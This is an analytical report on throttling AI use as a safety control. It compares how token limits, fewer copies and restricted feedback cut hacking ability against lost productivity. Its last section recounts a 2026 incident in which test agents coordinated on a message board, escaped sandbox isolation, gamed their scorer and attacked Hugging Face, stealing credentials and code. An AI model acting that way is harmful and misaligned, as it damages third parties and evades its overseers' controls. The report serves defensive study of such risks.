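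Average progress and completion therefore lead to different conclusions about the same exercise. The average number of steps completed rises fairly smoothly with the token budget, which suggests that cutting the budget would reduce the danger gradually. But no run stole the data with fewer than 30 million tokens, while some succeeded with more. Completion is the right measure for a plan that does its damage at the end, and a limit of 10 million tokens per run would have stopped every model AISI tried from stealing the data. If an attack does damage along the way, for instance by collecting passwords that somebody else could use, the average is more informative.

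The hacking range looks so different from the short exercises mainly because it is long. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, and found that both need more tokens the longer they would take a skilled person. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A token limit therefore removes long tasks of both kinds. Such a limit could block a long attack with little loss to a company that uses its model for many short jobs, but a company that gives its model week-long projects would lose those projects too.

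AISI also estimates time horizons, the length of task a model can manage, for different budgets. At the current frontier, a model that could spend 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The elasticity is 0.65, so halving the budget shortens the horizon by a bit more than a third. The success rates in the table all respond much less to budget, but they can't be compared directly with time horizons. It's also unclear how horizons relate to risk, since one seven times as long might make a catastrophe a thousand times more likely or no more likely at all.

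The 30 million figure will also become outdated. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the short hacking exercises with fewer tokens, which is what we would expect if the threshold were falling as described earlier. But the models mostly improved by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, and the token savings were less consistent across the other benchmarks. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's network attacks.

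### More agents on one job

The results of giving a job to several agents instead of one depend heavily on the job, even though adding agents might seem to be the opposite of throttling. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents talking directly to each other, and a mixture of the last two. The study tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The members of each team shared the same total computing power that the single agent had.

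A team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, because the work divides into parts. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could get about 45 percent of a benchmark right, since there was less left to gain and coordination still used tokens. When agents worked separately, none of them caught errors before they reached the final answer, and errors grew 17-fold by the paper's measure, compared with about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

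Depending on the task, a team could do better or worse than one agent from the start, so these results showed no critical mass of agents. Kim and colleagues' formula explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, although it usually predicted the best type of team.

McFadyen and colleagues tested a simpler division, in which ten agents share a token budget without communicating and the group succeeds if any one agent does. Splitting the tokens raised the success rate on expert academic questions from 42 to 61 percent. On real codebases the rate rose just from 67 to 70 percent, and only when the total budget was large enough for each agent to make a reasonable attempt. Three recent models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better at advanced mathematics when a single agent had all the tokens.

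All of this is useful work, but an agent planning a break-in also has to carry out steps in order. Steinhardt's point that copies can be exchanged for speed was already a reason not to cut copies while leaving all the chips running. These experiments provide some evidence that concentrating the computing power in fewer agents can make the newest models' work better as well as faster.

The results on how much usefulness throttling loses are encouraging. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens and the total kept rising. Token use doesn't measure how good the finished application is, so eight isn't necessarily the best number for a company that cares mostly about quality. But a company with thirty agents on one application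 could probably remove many of them without losing much usefulness, though it would lose more if each agent were building a different application.

### Groups that have to agree

Having more copies doesn't always make joint action more likely when the copies must talk their way to an agreement, though the plan that needed ten copies at once assumed it does. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which agents exchanged messages and tried to settle on a single number. The agents often failed to agree even though none had any reason to prefer one number to another, and larger groups failed more often. Adding a few faulty agents made agreement even less likely. In most failures the group ran out of time, and agents rarely settled on a corrupted answer.

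Other researchers have looked for the group size at which agreement breaks down. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and García showed each agent the opinions of its peers and let it choose between two options. If m is the majority's share minus the minority's, an agent picks the majority option with probability

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. With β at 2, a group split 60 to 40 moves to about 69 to 31 in the next round, and then further apart until nearly everyone agrees. With β at 0.8, the same group moves to 58 to 42 and drifts back towards an even split. The dividing line is 1, which makes this a true threshold.

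For some models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes exponentially unlikely above a certain size. That limit was about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, compared with roughly 200 people for informal human groups. The researchers found no limit for the more capable models, which could coordinate in groups of at least about 1,000.

A threshold of this kind works against throttling. If copies of a weaker model can agree in a group of 40 but not in a group of 1,000, cutting from 1,000 copies to 40 makes joint action easier. The re-analysis in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to what the agents can perceive of the group, so a better way of showing them everyone's opinion might remove it. A company worried about coordination should then pay more attention to what its copies can see of each other than to how many there are. Difficulty in reaching agreement also doesn't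 protect against copies making the same choice without discussing it, as Ezaki and colleagues' agents did.

The closest experimental match to the term "critical mass" is a study of how minorities change a group's habits. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name for something, until the whole population used one name. They then added agents committed to a different name and looked for the critical mass, the smallest number that could make everyone switch. A population of N agents counted as having switched when 95 percent of its last 3N meetings ended in a match, which for most models had to happen within 30 rounds. The critical mass varied by model, and the researchers tested names the population favoured strongly and weakly separately.

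This critical mass is a proportion of the population, so removing copies at random doesn't push a minority below it. For example, a company might have 1,000 agents, 150 of them running a suspect model, and 10 percent might be enough to change how the whole workforce of agents behaves. Halving the workforce at random leaves 75 suspect agents out of 500, which is still 15 percent. Replacing half of the suspect agents with agents that run a trusted model leaves 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5 percent, which is below the threshold. The result also depends on the deadline, because a smaller minority might have succeeded in 300 rounds. A convention about names is also harmless, and a trained model may give up a name far more readily than a rule against sabotage.

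### Tools and feedback

An agent may or may not have a way to check its work. Brown and colleagues measured the difference this makes on a set of competition-style maths problems. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, Llama 3 8B solved 82.9 percent of the problems in 100 attempts and 98.4 percent in 10,000. Without the checker, the team selected answers by two common methods, taking the most frequent answer or having another model score them. The better result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range. Removing the checker at 10,000 attempts therefore lowered the score by more (57 points) than cutting the attempts to 100 (15.5 points).

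McFadyen and colleagues varied the feedback given to agents that could submit an answer many times. After each submission, some agents learned whether the answer was correct, and the others learned only that the system had saved it. Resubmission raised scores on the expert academic questions by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on real codebases, where scores rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, presumably because an agent can check its answer by running the code. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

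These tests cover only useful work. In the hacking exercises, AISI always told the agents when they had succeeded, so the results don't measure how much worse they would have done without this feedback. Its absence would probably have hurt them less than it hurt the agents answering academic questions, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack on a computer has worked. AISI expects extra computing power to help most on tasks where agents can check their work, such as code, hacking and maths.

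Restricting feedback therefore looks promising, but the permission that lets a programmer's agent run tests also lets it try out an attack. A company could let agents run their own code on an isolated machine and block all contact with the systems they might attack. The agents would keep most of the feedback they need for work but couldn't learn whether a real target has the weakness they expect. This would be less of an obstacle to an attack that relied on widely used software, because the agents could practise on an identical copy.

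### How the slopes compare

Schaeffer and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of danger and value, because they fitted one formula to both. They measured value using seven Pythia models attempting 128 maths problems, and danger using six commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, that researchers had repeatedly pressed to comply with 159 harmful requests. The formula's constant b ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for the maths problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the harmful requests.

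At any given success rate, the elasticity is proportional to b. When half the tasks succeed, it lies between 0.13 and 0.26 for maths and between 0.18 and 0.34 for harmful requests. The elasticity is slightly higher for harmful requests, but the ranges overlap. With the median value of b for each group, halving the attempts lowers a 50 percent success rate to 42 percent for maths and 41 percent for harmful requests. The models differ between the two groups, and the danger is misuse by people, so even that small gap might have nothing to do with harm.

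Differences in success rates matter far more than differences in b. Imagine a useful job that succeeds 90 percent of the time with the present number of attempts, and a harmful one that succeeds 10 percent of the time. On the same two curves, halving the attempts lowers the useful job to 88 percent and the harmful one to about 5 percent. Throttling reduces risk much faster than usefulness here because the harmful task is harder, and the advantage would reverse for harm that came more easily than the work. (The fitted curves shouldn't be pushed to much lower success rates, where they imply that halving the attempts more than halves the successes. Independent attempts can't do that.)

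This advantage exists only where the company makes several attempts at each job and needs just one to succeed. If it already makes a single attempt at each job, running fewer copies means finishing fewer jobs, and the loss depends on what the unfinished jobs were worth.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all took the five useful benchmarks and the short hacking exercises under very similar conditions, so we can compare how computing budgets affect both. All four models were still improving at hacking at 50 million tokens, but they had stopped improving at medical conversations within 16,000. A company that sold only medical advice could therefore limit tokens drastically and make its model much less capable of hacking, with almost no loss in the quality of its advice. All four were also still improving at command-line work when they reached the limit of 10 million tokens,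 so a company that depends on this kind of work can't cut the budget as far without losing performance.

Even for such a company, a limit of 10 million tokens per task looks like a good compromise on these figures. Scores on the software benchmarks rise by only about a percentage point or less beyond their usual maximum budgets, while the 20-hour network attack needed at least 30 million tokens. Lowering the limit to 1 million would sacrifice a substantial part of the software results, and the 10 million limit would already have prevented the long attack.

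The limit's weakness is that most of the short hacking tasks models could solve took less than 10 million tokens. An agent could save notes at the end of one run for the next agent to continue from, much as the agents in these experiments continued from their own summaries. The long attack might then take several runs, each within the limit. To keep the threshold where AISI found it, a company would have to restrict what one run can leave for another, but some of its useful work depends on continuing from earlier runs.

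## How much value is lost when AI use is cut

Halving an agent's token budget often lowers its benchmark score only slightly. But a company earns money from finished projects, and an AI model usually does only part of each one. The company's loss from throttling the model depends heavily on how long this delays the rest of the project.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 10 months, with 6 months of AI work followed by 4 months of human work. If the company halves the AI's speed, the AI work takes 12 months and the project takes 16, so the company's output falls by 37.5 percent. At a tenth of the speed, the AI work takes 60 months and the project takes 64, which cuts output by about 84 percent.

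This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. If AI work takes a share f of the project's time at full speed, and its speed falls to a fraction s, output relative to full speed is

U = 1/(1 − f + f/s).

The elasticity of this curve equals the share of the project's time that AI work takes at the current speed. In the example, it is 0.6 at full speed, 0.75 at half speed and 0.94 at a tenth. Usefulness therefore falls more slowly than speed, as assumed in the threshold argument, but this advantage almost disappears in a deep cut. If AI work took only 20 percent of the time at full speed, output would fall by 17 percent at half speed and by 64 percent at a tenth.

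Amdahl's law assumes that people wait while the AI works. A company with several projects can avoid much of the waiting by having people review one project while the AI works on another. Its output then depends on the slowest stage. If the AI writes 1,000 software changes a week and people can review only 600, the company can cut the AI's work by 40 percent without finishing any less. Below 600 changes, every cut reduces output in proportion.

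### Dropping the least valuable uses first

When a company runs fewer copies of an AI, the value it loses depends on which jobs it drops. Suppose the copies do 1,000 jobs a week, half worth $1,500 each and half worth $500, for a total of $1 million. If the company halves the number of copies and drops all the $500 jobs, it keeps $750,000. If it drops jobs at random, it keeps about $500,000, so usefulness falls as fast as deployment. If it sorts 80 percent of each kind correctly, it keeps 400 of the $1,500 jobs and 100 of the $500 jobs, worth $650,000 in total.

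If the operator ranks jobs perfectly, the first cuts lose the least value, but this requires knowing what each job is worth before running it and which jobs depend on each other. A routine software test, for example, may look worthless until skipping it lets a faulty product reach customers. Somebody also has to overrule managers, who will tend to describe their own team's jobs as essential. The company could instead charge teams for AI copies, so that each team gives up the jobs it values least, though a team with a large budget may then outbid one whose work matters more.

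### What happened as companies used more AI

Studies of rising AI use give some idea of what a company would lose by reducing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably didn't cause all of this. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

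The company put no limit on tokens, and its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of only about 1.7 over the same months. That is an elasticity of about 0.18, which means halving the spending would reduce pull requests by 11 percent. The true elasticity may be higher, because Claude Code partly replaced another AI tool whose cost is not in the spending data, or lower, because other changes during those months may have raised output.

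He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. A company deciding where to cut AI use might therefore start with its older code. But the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their value, because one repair to an old program that every customer uses could be worth more than a dozen additions to a new one.

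Review was a bottleneck at the same company. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent. A modest cut in AI-written code would give people time to review more of what remained. But automated reviewers were checking 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent. If the throttle also applied to automated reviewers, people would have to take over that work, and the company could lose much more output than it would from the cut in coding alone.

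A larger study shows more directly how the gain levels off. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used 43 weeks of records from 16,223 Microsoft engineers. GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions while a programmer works. The researchers compared each engineer's output across weeks of different use, adjusting for time spent coding and browsing:

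| Interactions with Copilot in a week | Extra pull requests compared with no use | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 21% | 52% |
| 42 to 164 | 39% | 97% |
| 165 or more | 41% | 100% |

An engineer in the lightest group had at most a quarter as many interactions as one in the heaviest group, yet got about half the gain. This implies an elasticity below 0.5, even for a fairly deep cut. But the engineers chose when to use Copilot, so in light weeks they may have saved it for the tasks where it helped most. A throttle imposed by a company wouldn't necessarily preserve those uses. The engineers still wrote much of the code themselves, and a company whose agents do whole jobs may lose value much faster as it cuts use.

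In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar users from a year earlier. Developers using the full range of AI tools made 180 percent more commits, or saved batches of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. The elasticity of releases with respect to commits was therefore about 0.25. At that rate, halving the number of commits would reduce releases by about 16 percent.

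That figure understates the loss from throttling. People would have released some of this software without AI, so the value of the deployment is the 30 percent increase in releases. On a smooth curve with the same elasticity, that value falls only a little more slowly than deployment. A developer who kept half the extra commits would keep about 59 percent of the extra releases, and one who kept a tenth would keep about 14 percent.

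Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by saying that AI output is of limited use without human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace another. (Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5.) At 0.25, a simple version of their production formula is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, X is what the AI produces and H is human effort. Suppose that X is 2 and H is 1, so AI output is plentiful. Halving X costs 17 percent of finished output, cutting it to a quarter costs 50 percent, and cutting it to an eighth costs 74 percent. As with Amdahl's law, the first cut is cheap because people are the bottleneck, but deeper cuts make AI the bottleneck.

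Evidence from four app marketplaces is less favorable to AI. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Some of the added work may have been nearly worthless, in which case a company would lose little by dropping it. But customers may need more time to find the apps, and the data exclude software that companies build for themselves.

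People may also be able to do much of what the AI was doing. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new functions in the US in Python, a common programming language, but that this has raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Without the AI, those programmers would presumably lose far less than 29 percent of their output. A company whose AI writes 80 or 90 percent of its code has much less human capacity to replace it.

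### What happened when people lost access

Heilman and colleagues decided against an experiment that took Copilot away from some engineers, partly because it would measure the harm from losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one. A company considering throttling its AI use needs to know the size of that harm. Several natural experiments measure it, though most involve the sudden loss of one product while others stayed available.

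In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared GitHub users in Italy with users in three other European countries over the first four working days of the ban. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, and less experienced developers produced slightly more. An earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that users who listed an organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release software over the first two business days.

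*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over its full four weeks and found that productivity on GitHub fell by 6.4 percent. The longer period may have revealed delays that four days would miss. We can't infer much from either result about a deep cut today, because ChatGPT was then only a few months old, Copilot still worked, and Italians could get around the ban by connecting through another country.

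Outages cut access more completely, but only for a short time. Singapore Management University describes research in which stock trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found a 5.6 percent fall in trading by small investors. These studies show that some people stop or delay trading when they lose access to AI, but not how much value they lose, since an investor can trade an hour later and some of the missing trades may have been bad.

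A usage cap is closer to a throttle, because people can choose how to use a limited amount of AI. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes using AI to translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The first 30,000 lines took about a month on a $20 monthly subscription. The author then moved to a $200 subscription and still reached the weekly limit both weeks, the second time with three days left. The cap delayed the project but did not make it worthless, which is plausible for work that has no deadline and can stop and restart.

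*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea to manage without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks, dropped them or accepted lower standards. They also had to decide which tasks deserved their time, much as a company would have to rank its uses of AI. But one student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she didn't think she could do it alone. A sample of ten is too small to show how common this is, but the study suggests that a brief interruption can appear to do little harm because people put off whatever they can't do.

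The largest recent test of lost access began on 12 June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending the model a greeting every minute when it stopped answering. His next request returned an error message with instructions to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

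Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 people who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8 or other models. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The Fable 5 users opened about as many pull requests during Fable 5's suspension (5.0 a day) as before its release (4.8 a day).

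This is good evidence that programmers lost little when they had a nearly equal model to switch to, but almost no evidence about what they would lose if their AI use were cut by half or nine tenths. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, which gave them little time to become dependent on it. The acceptance rate was probably a weak measure of any loss, since developers merged almost all their pull requests anyway, usually without anyone else approving them.

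When the model returned, 26.9 percent of the group's pull requests named it, down from 82.3 percent before the suspension. Some users may have decided they didn't need it, but Anthropic had also capped it at half of subscribers' weekly limits and planned to charge for it separately. Android Authority (2026) reports that complaints led the company to postpone the change until 12 July. The low figure is therefore a poor measure of how much people valued the model.

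### Where value drops suddenly

All these studies average over many people, which can hide cases where a small extra cut makes AI useless for a job. This can happen when AI is slowed down and somebody is waiting for the answer. If an engineer could do a task by hand in 20 minutes and the AI does it in four, she saves 16 minutes by waiting for the result. At half speed, the AI takes eight minutes and saves her 12, a quarter less. At quarter speed, it saves her only four minutes, three quarters less. At a fifth of the speed, it saves her nothing. She will probably give up earlier if the wait breaks her concentration, or never notice the difference if she has other work to do.

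A limit on tokens can have the same effect on a single task. In program-repair tests, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports that a weaker model solved 11.1 percent of the tasks without a limit and none under any limit. All 108 of its limited runs used up their budgets. A stronger model's results changed with the size of the limit. A company that has to halve the weaker model's tokens would therefore do better to run half the tasks with full budgets. Out of 100 tasks, it could expect to solve five or six that way, and perhaps none if it halved the tokens for every task.

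Restricting access causes the sharpest drops in value. An agent that fixes faults in a program can do almost nothing without access to it. If the agent can edit the code but can't run it, it may still write useful repairs, but people then have to test them. The value lost by removing a permission therefore depends on the job, which is why it made sense for OpenAI to review its workloads one by one before restoring access.

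#### Losing a race

Competition can make even a small slowdown expensive. Suppose a company expects to finish a product in eight months, its rival will take ten, and whoever finishes first will win most of the market. If AI work takes 60 percent of the project's time, slowing the AI by 25 percent stretches the project to 9.6 months, and the company still wins. Slowing it by 30 percent pushes the project slightly past ten months, and the rival wins most of the market instead.

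Such a drop in value can occur close to full deployment, which is the opposite of what bottlenecks would lead us to expect. The threshold argument then loses one of its main attractions, that the first cut in AI use loses little value. But the size of the drop depends on how much second place is worth. A company that is far ahead can slow down and still finish first, and one that is certain to lose has no first prize to give up. Rivals may also slow down for their own reasons.

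Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that competition limits how far a company can restrict its product. Anthropic had wanted to charge separately for the model because it was worried about computing capacity, but it decided to keep the model in some subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), Willison attributes that decision mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic still kept the model at half the normal limits and left it out of the cheaper plans, so competition did not prevent every partial cut. This is one commentator's explanation of a pricing decision, and a race to develop the next model could leave companies much less room for such cuts.

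### Which cut costs the least

Removing access that a job doesn't need loses almost no value, whatever the job is. After that, the cut that loses the least value depends on whether someone is waiting for the AI to finish. An overnight job that normally runs from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. would finish at 8 a.m. at half speed, still before anyone arrives at 9. If an engineer is waiting at her desk for the result, the company would do better to keep the AI at full speed and drop less valuable jobs.

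| Kind of work | Cut that loses the least value | Cut that can lose most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate jobs with no deadline | Lower speed, or fewer copies if the company can rank the jobs | A token limit below what each job needs |
| Quick help for someone who is waiting | Fewer copies, dropping the least valuable uses | Lower speed |
| One long project whose steps must follow in order | Fewer copies, if extra ones add little | Lower speed, or loss of a tool that any step requires |
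| Work that piles up before human review | Lower speed or fewer copies, down to the rate of review | Loss of AI reviewers that people can't replace |
| Work in a close race | Fewer copies on side projects | Any cut that delays the finish past a rival's |

A company with several kinds of work shouldn't apply one throttle level to all of them. If it needs to halve its tokens, it could first slow overnight jobs so they finish just in time, and write code only as fast as people can review it. It would then have to drop jobs, starting with the least valuable, and the loss would depend on how well it had ranked them. Cutting to a tenth would probably use up all the savings that sacrifice little value and leave the company choosing between jobs it needs.

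## What the incidents of 2026 show about scale

Nobody has tested how far a dangerous deployment must be throttled before the danger goes away. The closest thing to field evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test attacked real people and organisations outside the tests. The best-documented attack involved about 700 copies, but in other cases one copy acted alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

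In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public, and of an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It gave the agents no direct internet access and intended them to work in isolation, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages.

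OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they had learned from six days at the company. Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two accounts give this timeline, in UTC:

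| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known note for other agents in the package store, asking for a missing file |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks the store offline. Staff find the intrusion and rebuild the store, which erases the notes |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes with tens of thousands of agents. Some reach the internet, and two new message boards start |
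| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents extract confidential files from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their own commands on its servers at 16:07 |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons. Others continue the attack |
| 13 July | The remaining agents copy private source code before Hugging Face locks them out |
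| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents did. It stops the tests and discloses the incident |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, roughly 6 percent used the board. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

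The size of the group is a poor guide to how many agents such an attack needs, because much of the group's effort went into a problem that didn't exist. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers they hadn't obtained properly, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that it had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

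### What single agents did, and what the group added

A single agent took most of the decisive steps, but often with something that other agents had contributed.

| Step | Who took it | Contribution from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the main message board | One agent | None; it didn't know about the other new board |
| Finding Hugging Face credentials | One agent | A request on the board for credentials |
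| Extracting confidential files from Hugging Face | The same agent | Possibly lessons from others' failed attempts the day before |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | One agent | An earlier check that the approach could work, and hundreds of agents working on the problem |
| Learning part of how the scorer ran | One agent, at the end of its run | Technical help from at least half a dozen agents, after others had failed |

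Even so, OpenAI might not have seen the same attack if it had run only one agent. Suppose 500 agents independently search for a way in, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of finding one. At least one of them succeeds about 63 percent of the time. With 50 agents, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The successful agent works alone in both cases, so we can't tell from one agent's discovery how much it depended on the number of agents searching.

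Some steps probably didn't depend on a large number of attempts. Agents improvised a message board in May, and in July they independently started two more within hours of each other. OpenAI also reports that two agents separately gained control of the machines running their test environments on 9 July. When several agents make the same discovery, a smaller group would probably make it too, though perhaps later.

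Only about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face when one of them made the first breach, confirming that it could extract files. The proportion then rose to more than 90 percent, so most of the agents joined after that breach. By the time an agent could run commands on the servers, 11 and a half hours after the first breach, hundreds were working on the problem. The agents then gained administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A smaller deployment might therefore have done much more to limit how fast and how far the attack spread than to reduce the chance of a first breach.

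An agent couldn't have done some of the work alone, because submitting an answer ended its run before it could use what it learned from the scorer's response. Agents on the message board that had little budget left or expected to fail risked their own tasks to gather this information for others. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's results. But they say the coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helped them, and they never saw the group find a general way to fool the scorer.

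The two July boards also make it harder to explain heavy use by a critical mass of agents, because both drew on the same pool and only one became busy. The earlier board started about five hours before the main one but attracted far less use. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. If 6 percent of agents joined whatever the size of the deployment, 1,000 agents would supply 60 users, slightly more than the main board had after three hours. The true share might be much lower in a small deployment, since an agent is more likely to find a busy board than a quiet one.

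Once the attack began, the copies acted much as if they had made a single decision. About 95 percent were instances of the research model. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined quickly, although many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues quote one that refused. They didn't test whether the agents acted alike because they shared weights, had similar tasks or read the same messages, but the result fits the earlier warning that copies may not make independent choices.

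### Agents running together, and notes left for later

Agents can also build on work that others did before them. About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget contacted the board's founder. The founder sent its notes to the new agent, which went on to assign hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The two agents overlapped, but the founder could have left the same notes for an agent that started after the founder had stopped.

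On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a different set of agents running on another internal model used stolen keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. OpenAI reports that the new agents regained administrator control of the store with this material, without having to repeat the original theft.

The agents of early July had no such notes, because rebuilding the store on 6 July had erased them. However, the research model had been trained while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to collaborate, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the model later. Running fewer copies after training would not remove that habit.

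The work agents leave behind matters most when it can replace work done at the same time. If each agent can continue a search from the last one's notes, running fewer agents only slows the plan down, as in the race against discovery. But notes can't replace the missing agents when a plan needs many of them to act at once. The agents could have spread most of July's searching over a longer time, but taking over many servers before anybody could close them depended at least partly on how many agents were running at once.

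### Time and access

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its customers can use, and found that those with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. The agent that started the main board asked other agents for help seven hours after discovering that it could write to the shared store. A six-hour limit would have stopped that agent before its first message, but others might have started a board anyway.

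The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises the combination of an unsolvable problem and a large budget. An agent with a solvable task could finish and stop, while the others kept looking for another way to pass. Running fewer agents with the same mix of tasks and budgets would have left each one with the same reasons to cheat.

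OpenAI intended to give agents only narrow access, but they got around the block on internet access by exploiting the package store. Some reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first message on either new board, so getting online didn't require the later group of 1,200. Any agent could use the store to reach the internet or leave a message. Even one copy therefore posed some danger if it had access to the store, and removing that access would have forced any number of copies to find another route.

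### What a smaller run might have changed

Nobody reran the test with fewer agents, so the case can't show how the risk would have changed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI developed a new test of how often its models compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions used in its products. That comparison didn't vary the number of agents.

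The sudden end of many runs on 12 July was the closest thing to an experiment with throttling. By early that morning, all 11 agents that an AI analysis rated as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and traffic on the board fell sharply. But over the next 24 hours, the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face credentials, downloaded a large private dataset, joined the company's private network and copied its source code. Agents also regained administrator control of OpenAI's package store on 13 July.

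A large cut in the number of agents therefore didn't stop the attack once it was well under way. This is evidence against a high critical mass for the later stages, but not for the earlier ones, because the remaining agents already had the stolen credentials and the group's tools. Many agents may also have remained. The cut resembled a throttle imposed when a plan is half finished, which protects much less than one in place from the start.

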